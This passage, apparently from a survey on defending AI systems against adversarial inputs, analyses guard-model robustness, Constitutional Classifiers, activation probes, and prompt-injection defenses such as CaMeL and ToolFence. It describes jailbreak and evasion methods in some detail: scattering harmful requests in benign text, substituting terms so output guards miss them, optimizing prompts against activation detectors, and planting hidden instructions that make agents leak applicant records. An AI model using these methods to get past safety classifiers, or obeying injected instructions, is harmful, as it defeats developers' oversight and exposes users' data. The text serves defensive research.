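| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.71% | 48.58% | 0.77% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.00% | 23.55% | 0.06% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.12% | 51.35% | 0.49% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.90% | 50.00% | 0.58% |

The first column matters most for security, because a flip there means the guard confidently flagged a response but passed a reworded version. The figures count a response as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases changed the label, so they can be much higher than the evasion rate for a single attempt. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of flipping the label, a response with ten paraphrases would have about a 40% chance of at least one flip.

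Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many responses fell in each range, but the rates suggest that the first range held very few. The smallest samples that could produce the six rates in the first column are 2, 4, 5, 14, 18 and 32 responses. The true counts could be multiples of these, but rates from samples of several hundred would rarely all reduce to such simple fractions. A rate of 0.06% in the last column requires more than 1,500 responses. If the 60% for the larger Granite model means three responses out of five, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 95%. All six guards had some confident flips, but the rates are too uncertain to rank the guards.

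#### Training a guard to be consistent

To reduce the flips, Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned each guard to give all versions of a response the same score. For a set of n paraphrases with scores pᵢ, they chose a target p̂ and minimized

(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

The target comes from the guard's own scores, so this method needs no human labels. Using the mean score as the target can teach the guard to miss harm. Suppose five versions of a harmful response score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.52, so training toward it would teach the guard to pass all five.

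The alternative is to set the target based on the shape of the score distribution. The method converts each score to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and uses the quartiles to check for a long tail on either side. The target is the 25th percentile if a few versions score much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few score much less safe, and around the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetric. In the example, the target is 0.25, and the guard learns to flag all five versions.

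Training toward the mean often gave the fewest flips, but only by pushing scores upward until some guards rated nothing as confidently unsafe. A guard that passes everything never flips, just as a detector that catches nothing has a gap of zero. Training toward the mean slightly lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels, while training toward the shape-dependent target raised it in five of the six guards.

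After training, the average flip rate fell by about 58%, from 36.1% to 14.9%. This average gives each of the three ranges equal weight, although one range probably held very few responses. Training also moves responses between ranges. For the smaller Granite model, the rate in the confidently unsafe range was 9.03% after training, which is only possible with at least 144 responses, while the rate before training is consistent with a sample of 14.

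Temperature scaling divides each score's log-odds by a constant, which moves scores closer to 0.5 or farther from it but never across it. It therefore can't change any decision made at a threshold of 0.5, yet it lowered the average flip rate from 36.1% to 21.1%. Splitting the responses at 0.5 avoids this problem.

| Guard model | Flips, originally unsafe | Flips, originally safe | BeaverTails accuracy |
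|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3, 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| LLaMA Guard 3, 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |

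By this measure, the average flip rate for responses that the guard first rated unsafe fell from 68% to 45%, but rewording still got many flagged responses through. Flips from safe to unsafe became more common in five of the six guards.

Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles missing from the training data, including legal language and pirate talk. Flips in the confidently unsafe range fell for all six guards, which suggests that the guards learned more than the particular paraphrases they were trained on. In the confidently safe range, flips fell for three guards and rose for the other three.

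A guard that scores paraphrases consistently can still be wrong. If most versions of a harmful response already score as safe, the target score will be high, and training will teach the guard to pass the few versions it used to catch. The study also covers only natural rewording, so it doesn't show how the trained guards would do against someone searching for a paraphrase that passes.

### From written rules to training examples

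Sharma and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, took another approach, in which the labels come from written rules. A model generates many differently worded examples of each rule, and the guard trains on those. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a list of rules, called a constitution, that describes both harmful and harmless content. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry.
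2. Have a language model without safety training write requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless responses. Another model removes any refusals.
3. Vary the examples while keeping their labels, by translating them, paraphrasing them, applying known jailbreak techniques and combining these changes. A language model also invents new attacks.
4. Add a large collection of ordinary harmless text.
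5. Train one guard on inputs and another on outputs, then set both thresholds.

Like Rapid Response, the method trains a guard on generated variants, but it starts from rules, so the developer doesn't have to wait for an attack. When the rules change, the developer can generate new data. However, the labels are only as good as the generating model's interpretation of the rules, and the data lacks any variation that nobody thought of.

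The input guard can block a request before the model responds. Its training examples include requests that set up a code so that the response looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the request. After each token the model writes, the output guard estimates how likely the complete response is to be harmful, and the system stops the response once the estimate reaches a threshold.

Stopping is final, so the decision depends on the highest score so far:

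score after T tokens = max over t ≤ T of p(harmful | first t tokens)

Harmless text at the end of a response can't lower this maximum, so the output guard is monotone for text added at the end. Harmless text placed before or inside the harmful part can still lower the scores. Sharma and colleagues first trained the guard on the separate score at each token, which makes learning more stable, and gradually switched to the maximum.

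#### Two systems with different results

The study's two main results come from different systems. The first was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. The participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed responses to nearly all harmful questions in a field. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that got responses to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

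However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so nobody could have used it in practice. A guard that refuses so much will stop many attacks even if it is poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The more successful reports often reworded harmful questions as harmless-looking ones. Sharma and colleagues believe that this mostly exploited the automatic grading, which gave credit for general technical details of little use to an attacker. If they are right, many of these rewordings were not variants of the attack, because rewording the question also removed the harm.

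The second system covered only chemical weapons and used smaller guards. Sharma and colleagues tested it automatically on jailbreaks, including 5,681 attempts that used methods absent from the variations the guards were trained on. The system blocked about 95% of these held-out attempts, while the model without guards blocked 14%. Refusals on 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The guards added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

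The second system is therefore practical, but people spent thousands of hours attacking only the prototype, which was impractical. The held-out attempts all targeted the same ten questions, so they varied much more in form than in subject.

### Judging a response together with its request

Guards that check the input and output separately leave a gap that an attacker can exploit. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two kinds of attack that got past the earlier design. One scatters a harmful request in pieces across a long harmless text, so that the input guard doesn't flag any piece. The other gets the model to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that a guard that receives only the output doesn't flag the response.

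These disguises make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to a difficult set of science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

An exchange classifier addresses this by scoring the response together with the request. It can more easily recognize a substituted word when its input includes the request that introduced the substitution. This removes one case of missing context but uses about 50% more computation than the earlier design.

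#### Escalation

Most traffic is plainly harmless, so running the larger guard on all of it wastes computation. Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller guard in front of it that passes on only suspicious exchanges. A flag from the smaller guard doesn't cause a refusal, so its threshold can be low enough to flag many harmless exchanges.

In the first version, the first guard used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of the traffic to it. The average compute per exchange was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of using the large guard alone. The weakness is that an attack the first guard misses never reaches the second.

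#### Activation probes

The final version replaces the cheap guard with an activation probe. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of internal values, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up:

p(harmful) = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, W and b are learned, and σ turns the total into a probability. The protected model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard with 4 billion parameters.

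Training the probe is harder than it looks, because each label describes a whole exchange. A harmful response may begin with several harmless sentences, and an ordinary loss would push the probe to treat those as suspicious too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens to get zₜ, then weight the loss at each token by

wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. With τ = 1 and three positions that score −2, −2 and 3, the last position gets 98.7% of the weight. The harmless opening of a harmful response then hardly affects the loss. In a harmless exchange, one high score dominates the loss instead, which is appropriate because a single false flag would stop the whole response.

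On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. It did almost as well as a separate guard based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe's errors overlapped less with that guard's than the errors of two separate guards overlapped with each other, so combining the probe with the guard helped. The final system escalates about 5.5% of traffic and uses a weighted average for those exchanges, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

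The probe flagged more harmless science questions than the separate guards did, so it may be relying partly on topic, which is a proxy for harm. Reading a model's internals doesn't by itself solve the proxy problem, because activations represent topic and style as well as anything related to harm.

Attackers can also optimize against detectors that read a model's activations. Zhang and colleagues attacked HiddenDetect, which flags a prompt when the model's activations resemble those associated with refusals. With full access to the model and the detector, they searched for prompts that worked while keeping this resemblance low. On two small open models, 78% and 90% of the attacks both worked and escaped detection. Zhang and colleagues' own detector, which follows how activations change from layer to layer, still caught 85% of adaptive attacks on one of these models. Such a search would be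 much harder for customers of a commercial model, who usually can't see its activations.

A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, and a threshold may not suit another model either. When Azov and colleagues applied an activation-based detector's settings to a new model, resetting only the threshold raised its F1 score by 0.17 on text, to 0.79, and by 0.30 on images, to 0.98. A developer who replaces the protected model therefore has to retrain the probe and recheck its false alarm rate.

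#### Robustness, refusals and cost

Cunningham and colleagues asked people to attack each system using eight target questions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got substantial responses to more than five of the questions. The table shows the amount of computation relative to the earlier design with two separate guards.

| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million attempts | Traffic refused |
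|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier uses about 40 times as much compute as the final system, and the earlier design uses about 29 times as much, though some of the saving comes from newer models and more efficient software.

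The refusal rate also improved, but by less than the often-quoted drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 chemical-weapons system, while the older design in this comparison had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more often than either of the versions without a probe.

The gain in robustness is less certain because it is based on so few vulnerabilities. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable and each attempt had the same small chance of success, attackers would still find at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities in the last system about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds of testing.

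Participants in the program found no universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours. They found none for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and considerable effort. A failed search mostly shows how much effort an attack takes, and more capable attackers may put in more effort.

### Harmless examples that resemble attacks

To reduce false alarms, a developer can train the guard on harmless examples that look like attacks, which Zhang and colleagues call pseudo-malicious prompts. One is a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. If the training data contains many questions like this, the word "criminal" predicts the label less well, and the guard has to learn to rely on other features of the prompt.

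In the earlier set of 1,000 messages, the marker word appeared in 95 harmful messages and 9 harmless ones. Adding 86 harmless messages that contain the word would make these counts equal, so a detector could no longer use the word's presence alone to decide whether to flag a message. But the messages without the word would still include only 5 harmful ones and 891 harmless ones. The detector could still treat the word's absence as a sign of harmlessness, and would then miss attacks that leave it out.

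Harmless lookalikes therefore reduce false alarms but do little to prevent evasion. To prevent it, the developer also needs harmful examples that don't contain the word, which the rewordings in Constitutional Classifiers can provide. But a guard trained on the rewordings without the lookalikes may learn to flag everything on the topic.

Sharma and colleagues consider harmless rules essential for limiting refusals. An improved system covering the same subject areas as the prototype had many more harmless rules and refused about 1.74% of traffic, compared with the prototype's 44%. It also had new thresholds and more varied training data, so this comparison doesn't show how much the harmless rules contributed. The improved system did better than the prototype on a sample of the old attacks, but people didn't attack it directly.

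A developer can check for the same problem by measuring the false alarm rate separately on harmless questions from the sensitive field. The rate can be 0.05% across all traffic but much higher among chemists, who send only a small part of that traffic.

### When the text doesn't show the harm

Even a guard that interprets every text correctly can make mistakes if harm depends on something outside the text. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods in order to prevent theft. A thief could send the same message, and a guard that receives only the text has to give both requests the same score.

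Suppose 1,000 people send that message and 20 of them plan to steal. Flagging it causes 980 false alarms, and passing it misses all 20 thieves. More training can't help the model tell the senders apart, because their messages are identical. The stated reason is also a poor guide, since a thief can easily claim to own a shop. If the model is meant to detect harmful intent, the apparent meaning of a message is itself only a proxy.

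Splitting a task causes a similar problem. Some attackers of the 2025 prototype broke harmful tasks into parts that each looked harmless. An exchange classifier can connect a response to its request, but it can't connect one person's requests from different accounts, and the remaining steps may happen outside the system.

One way around this is to define the property by content instead of intent. For example, the rules in Constitutional Classifiers restrict instructions for producing certain chemicals, no matter who asks. In principle, a guard can tell from the text whether it contains such instructions. But the guard will also refuse people who have a legitimate reason to ask, and a more accurate guard would still refuse them because the rule requires it.

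The other way is to use evidence from outside the text that is hard to forge, as the monotone malware detector did with digital signatures. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos through verification programs. Verification is better evidence of a user's purpose than a sentence in a prompt, but it is still a proxy, because someone at a verified organization could misuse the model or lose control of an account.

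### Deployed guards in late 2026

The history of Fable shows how hard it is to balance misses against false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company set the safeguards conservatively at the June launch and expected them to catch some harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and when they did, a less capable model responded instead. That rate can't be compared directly with the probe system's 0.05% refusal rate, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable's safeguards also covered cybersecurity.

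Days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and said the technique exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass.

Fable 5 returned by July 1 with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique. Earlier repairs in Go and malware detection also worked well against the attacks that prompted them, so the evasion rate for variants would be more informative.

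False alarms led Anthropic to loosen its biology safeguards. In August, it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It still blocked work with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. A guard can't reliably tell from the text which use a virologist has in mind, so a content rule refuses more legitimate work in these fields than in others.

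In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had recently paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." Each harmful request that gets through can do more damage with a more capable model, so a miss rate that was acceptable for one model may be too high for the next.

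## Limits on what an undetected attack can do

Every detector described so far misses some attacks, but an attacker often has to do more than evade the detector. A sticker that fools a car's camera is harmless until the car acts on the mistake, and instructions hidden in an email are harmless until an AI agent follows them. A defender can limit the damage at this later stage without recognizing the attack, much as a patch certificate holds whatever the patch looks like. One way is to rely on evidence the attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from. Another is to restrict what the system can do with untrusted input.

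### Signs that a car remembers

The sticker attacks described earlier fooled individual models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried such attacks on four popular cars from 2023 and 2024. The stickers were meant to keep a car from detecting a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. Car makers don't publish the models their cars use, so the researchers designed the stickers against two public models and checked whether they also worked on the cars. They used three published attack methods and tested each car only on the signs it could recognize, which gave 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times.

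The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, they worked on every run. Both involved a stop sign and the same car, and one used the method of Eykholt and colleagues. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major factor. They showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory. A fake sign has to work only once on such a car, while a sticker meant to hide a real sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store it.

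Suppose the car's approach consists of m segments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack succeeds in segment j with probability pⱼ. If the segments are independent, the probabilities of success for the whole approach are

hiding a real sign: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₘ)

With five segments and a 50% chance of success in each, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and faking 96.9%. Earlier studies usually reported the average success rate per video frame, which would be 50% for both. The segments probably aren't independent, since a sticker that works at one distance may well work at the next. That would narrow the difference, but hiding would never be easier than faking at the same success rate per segment.

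The formulas can change which attack appears more successful. When one team had full knowledge of the model, its stickers hid a stop sign in 87.1% of frames, about three times the success rate of its fake signs. After accounting for memory, Wang and colleagues calculated success rates of 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking.

A car could instead wait for several detections before storing a sign. If it needed three out of five in the example above, each attack would succeed half the time. Requiring more detections would make faking a sign harder but hiding one easier, much as raising a detector's threshold does.

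Memory can't be the whole explanation for the failed attacks, because the one car without it resisted every sticker and two of the attacks fooled a car that had it. The stickers may not have worked on the cars' own models, which the researchers couldn't inspect. The researchers also drove at only 5 mph for safety. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 meters, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so a car with memory had many more chances to detect the sign than it would in traffic. They tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the evidence that faking is easier comes from the formulas and from tests on public models.

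### Watching what a program does

Malware that looks harmless as a file can still be detected by its behavior when it runs. Behavioral malware analysis records a program's actions, such as opening files or starting other programs, and a detector classifies the recording. Developers usually collect these recordings in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious programs.

*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared sandbox recordings with recordings from the computers of an antivirus company's customers. These are the approximate detection rates at a false alarm rate of 1%.

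| Training recordings | Test recordings | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 95% |
| Sandbox | Customers' computers | 17% |
| Customers' computers | Customers' computers | 49% |

Part of the drop occurs because antivirus products first run checks that need less computation, and the behavioral detector gets only the programs that those checks couldn't classify. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the sandbox test for this, the detection rate fell from 95% to about 60%.

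Much of the rest comes from differences between environments. The same program can behave differently on two computers, and a lot of malware stops early if it detects a sandbox. Very short recordings were therefore a sign of malware in the sandbox data, and the detectors learned to rely on them. On customers' computers, the malware had no sandbox to avoid, so very short recordings no longer indicated it. A program's behavior is closer to the underlying property than its file contents are, but a detector can still learn a proxy from how the behavior was recorded.

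Kaya and colleagues trained the detectors to classify different recordings of the same program consistently. Together with other changes, this raised the two lower rates only to about 22% and 52%. The customer recordings date from 2018 and the test set included only about 400 malicious programs, so today's rates may differ. The researchers also used the test data to choose their best models, so the results are probably better than they would be in practice.

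Even when antivirus software correctly detects a program on a customer's computer, the program has already started. The software can stop the program and delete its files, but it can't take back a password the program has already sent.

### Separating instructions from data

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as email or a database, so prompt injection can make it take harmful actions as well as write the wrong text. Some guards try to recognize injected instructions by their wording, which has the problems described earlier. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, instead favor defenses that classify inputs by source, which an attacker can't change by rewording an email.

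CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a well-known defense of this kind. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a colleague's address in some meeting notes and send that person the budget. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A "privileged" model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the address and sends the budget there. It never reads the notes.
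2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, opens the notes and passes them to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return the address.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, the values and their labels, and then allows or denies the action.

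If the notes contain a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tools and the program has no step that deletes anything. The attacker can still get the model to return the wrong address. The program would then run as planned and send the budget to the attacker. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what the policies are meant to prevent. A policy could deny the action here because the recipient isn't allowed to read the budget.

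#### Protection and cost

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested CaMeL on several collections of attacks. The table shows results for agents based on the Qwen3-max model. The last two columns give the share of tasks completed when nobody attacked.

| Where the attack is | Attacks that succeed, no defense | With CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defense | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data the agent reads (AgentDojo) | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 43.1% |
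| Descriptions of tools (MCPTox) | 38.1% | 12.3% | 67.2% | 44.4% |
| Spread over many steps (AgentLAB) | 76.3% | 35.2% | 62.4% | 40.1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack in the first collection, which contains the kind of attack it is designed for. Some attacks in the second collection probably succeeded because CaMeL's privileged model treats tool descriptions as trusted. Separating trusted from untrusted text helps only if the attacker can't write the trusted text.

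The performance loss is large in all three rows. CaMeL also took about 13 times as long as an undefended agent on a sample of AgentDojo tasks. Li, Cao and Xiao were testing a competitor to their own defense, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which used CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate on a set of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

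Those systems ran without policies, so the figures include only the loss from separating instructions from data. Garby and colleagues report that turning the policies on halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures came from setting the plan before reading the data. If the meeting notes refer to another file for the address, an ordinary agent can open that file. CaMeL can't, unless the privileged model already included that step in the program. Stronger models may be better at including such steps in advance, which would be consistent with their smaller losses.

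They may also need the protection less, at least against familiar attacks. In a separate test of 949 attacked tasks, GPT-5.5 without CaMeL resisted every attack. But these attacks didn't adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which every leading model failed at least sometimes.

#### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately leaves a gap. In one experiment, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent fetched the applicants' records, which contained a hidden instruction to email the records to an outside address. The coordinator treated the records as untrusted data but put the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as instructions from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

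Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and zero with the two channels. The second channel lowered the completion rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

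These limits depend on the interpreter tracking where every value came from. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes fails to do this, and they built an alternative with computer-checked proofs about how information can flow. Their system resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies.

### Checking a purchase instead of the sales text

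Restrictions can have much smaller drawbacks when the permitted actions are narrow and well defined, as in a payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent shop for its user and requires signatures on the user's request, the cart and the payment. The signatures prove that nobody altered these records afterward, but not that the cart is what the user wanted. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) show in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that a merchant can exploit this through the text of a product description. The success rates below are for models in the Gemini Flash-Lite line, which AP2's sample agents use.

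| What the merchant's text changes | Attack success, no defense | Check in the new defense | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose payment details the agent looks up | 90% | The lookup accepts only the current session, not a name | Impossible by design |
| What is in the cart | 56% | The cart must match the products and prices on display | All seven kinds of altered cart rejected |
| Which of the displayed products the agent picks | 73.3% | The user confirms the extra spending | 0 of 68 blocked, all 68 sent to the user |

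The first two checks don't use the merchant's description. If the listing showed headphones for $80 and the cart contains them for $95, the check rejects the cart, whatever the description says. A cart that matches the listing always passes, so these checks cause no false alarms as long as the record of the listing is accurate.

The defense also includes a content scanner that looks for suspicious instructions in the description. Louck and colleagues had two language models rewrite malicious descriptions, using the scanner's verdicts as feedback. The rewritten versions evaded the scanner for 79% of the instructions to alter a cart and 17% of the instructions to look up another person's details. The scanner also wrongly blocked 6 of 50 varied harmless texts. Rewording can't defeat the other checks, because they compare the cart with the listing and never use the description.

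Those checks can't detect the third attack. For example, the merchant falsely states that the cheaper product is discontinued and a more expensive one replaces it. The agent picks the expensive one, and the cart shows a real product at its real price. The false sentence isn't an instruction, and an honest merchant could write the same sentence when it is true.

The defense therefore asks the user to confirm when the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest match. This caught all 68 successful attacks. Among harmless requests in which a more expensive product was the right choice, it interrupted all 16 where the user had set no budget and none of the eight with a budget. A merchant can still avoid the check by promoting a product that costs no more than the cheapest match. The confirmation also protects only users who read it, and Li, Cao and Xiao note that people approve the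 vast majority of permission requests.

### Getting the permissions right

How well a restriction limits an attack depends on how specifically it defines what the agent may do. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and an attacker's message gives a different account number. A rule that lets the agent use the payment tool would allow payment to either account. Li, Cao and Xiao measured how many unauthorized actions an agent could take as they made its permissions more specific.

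| What the permission specifies | Unauthorized actions allowed, banking tasks | Unauthorized actions allowed, memory attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Also where the details must come from | 84.5% | 79.6% |
| Also the stage of the task | 45.2% | 39.8% |
| Also the number of uses | 6.0% | 0.0% |

None of the four versions blocked a legitimate action in this test. Each drop depends partly on how many violations of that kind the researchers included, so the table doesn't show which detail matters most in practice. But an agent allowed to use a tool for any purpose has little protection.

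All five remaining unauthorized actions came from one task, in which the user's own request contained the attacker's account number and described it as a new landlord's. Checking the number's source couldn't help, because the user was a trusted source. A tenant who fell for a fake letter could make the same request.

Very specific permissions can block useful work. A website may email the user a login code with instructions to enter it on a certain page, and an agent that ignores all outside instructions can't finish logging in. ToolFence, the defense by Li, Cao and Xiao, handles such cases by using a separate model to approve actions the original permissions left out. In one test, agents under attack completed 44.3% of tasks with this step, 35.8% without it, and 40.1% with no defense.

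However, the model that approves new permissions is a kind of detector, and attackers can try to fool it. Li, Cao and Xiao found that attackers could spread instructions over several records until a malicious action looked like a necessary part of the task, and the model sometimes granted permissions that were too broad. In the AgentLAB test with Qwen3-max, 29.4% of attacks succeeded against ToolFence.

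### When the output is the harm

Some attacks succeed as soon as the system produces text. If a chatbot gives someone detailed instructions for making a weapon, the text itself is harmful, and there is no later action, such as a payment or an email, for a policy to block. The operator can limit who has access to the chatbot, but a guard model still has to check the chatbot's output for the people who do.

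Agents have the same problem when they report to a person. In CaMeL, instructions hidden in a document can't add an action to the program, but they can change the summary that the quarantined model writes. If the user asked only for a summary, the program runs correctly, but the user reads whatever the attacker wanted the summary to say. The interpreter can label the summary as coming from an untrusted document, but the label doesn't show whether the summary is true.

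## Testing against an attacker who knows the defense

Where nothing downstream can limit the harm, a defender has to rely on the detector and needs to know how often it fails. Running a collection of known attacks usually gives too favorable an answer, because people wrote those attacks for other defenses. A better test has five steps:

1. Fix the threat model.
2. Confirm that each variant still has the underlying property.
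3. Run a fixed set of known attacks.
4. Let an attacker who knows the defense adapt to it, within a stated budget.
5. Report misses, false alarms and usefulness together.

The fourth step is the hardest to do well. Researchers learned this when stronger attacks quickly got past defenses that had looked robust in their developers' own tests.

### Defenses that only appeared robust

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which to shift each pixel to increase the model's error. A defense can make the gradient useless without removing the weakness, as in Tramèr and Boneh's digit experiments. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference whose developers claimed they could withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. The apparent robustness of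 seven came from unusable gradients. Attacks that worked around this problem defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, all within the threat models the defenses' developers had chosen.

One of the seven defenses converted each pixel's brightness into a row of on-off values and combined this with adversarial training. Its developers reported 80% accuracy under their own attack, but only 67% on images designed to fool a different model. An attacker who knows everything about a model can use those images too, so the developers' attack was too weak. A stronger one cut accuracy to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The conversion had made the model easier to attack, probably because the adversarial training had used the weak attack.

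Researchers responded by testing their defenses against adaptive attackers. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 recent defenses they examined, although almost all of them had passed an adaptive test. They needed no new techniques. Many developers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defense without changing it to suit the new one. Others had set the attack to maximize a bad proxy, a quantity that didn't reliably correspond to success, so even a perfect search could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated, because each defense needs its own attack.

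The same thing happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

### Setting the rules

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) advises assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works. The defender may keep a small secret, as long as it is easy to replace and the attacker can't work it out by sending test inputs. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input can meet this standard, but a hidden threshold usually can't, because an attacker can find it by trial and error.

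The threat model also protects the defender from unfair criticism. If a developer claims only that padding can't evade a detector, an attack that deletes content doesn't refute the claim, though it may show that the claim is too narrow to be of much use.

The tester should also fix what the defense is allowed to read. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports a case in which the attack, prompts, defense and judge stayed the same, but the defense had a significant benefit in either three of four settings or none, depending only on which text filled a slot inside the system. A guard that receives a clean summary of the user's task during testing but not in deployment will look better than it is, and a stronger attack would not reveal the problem.

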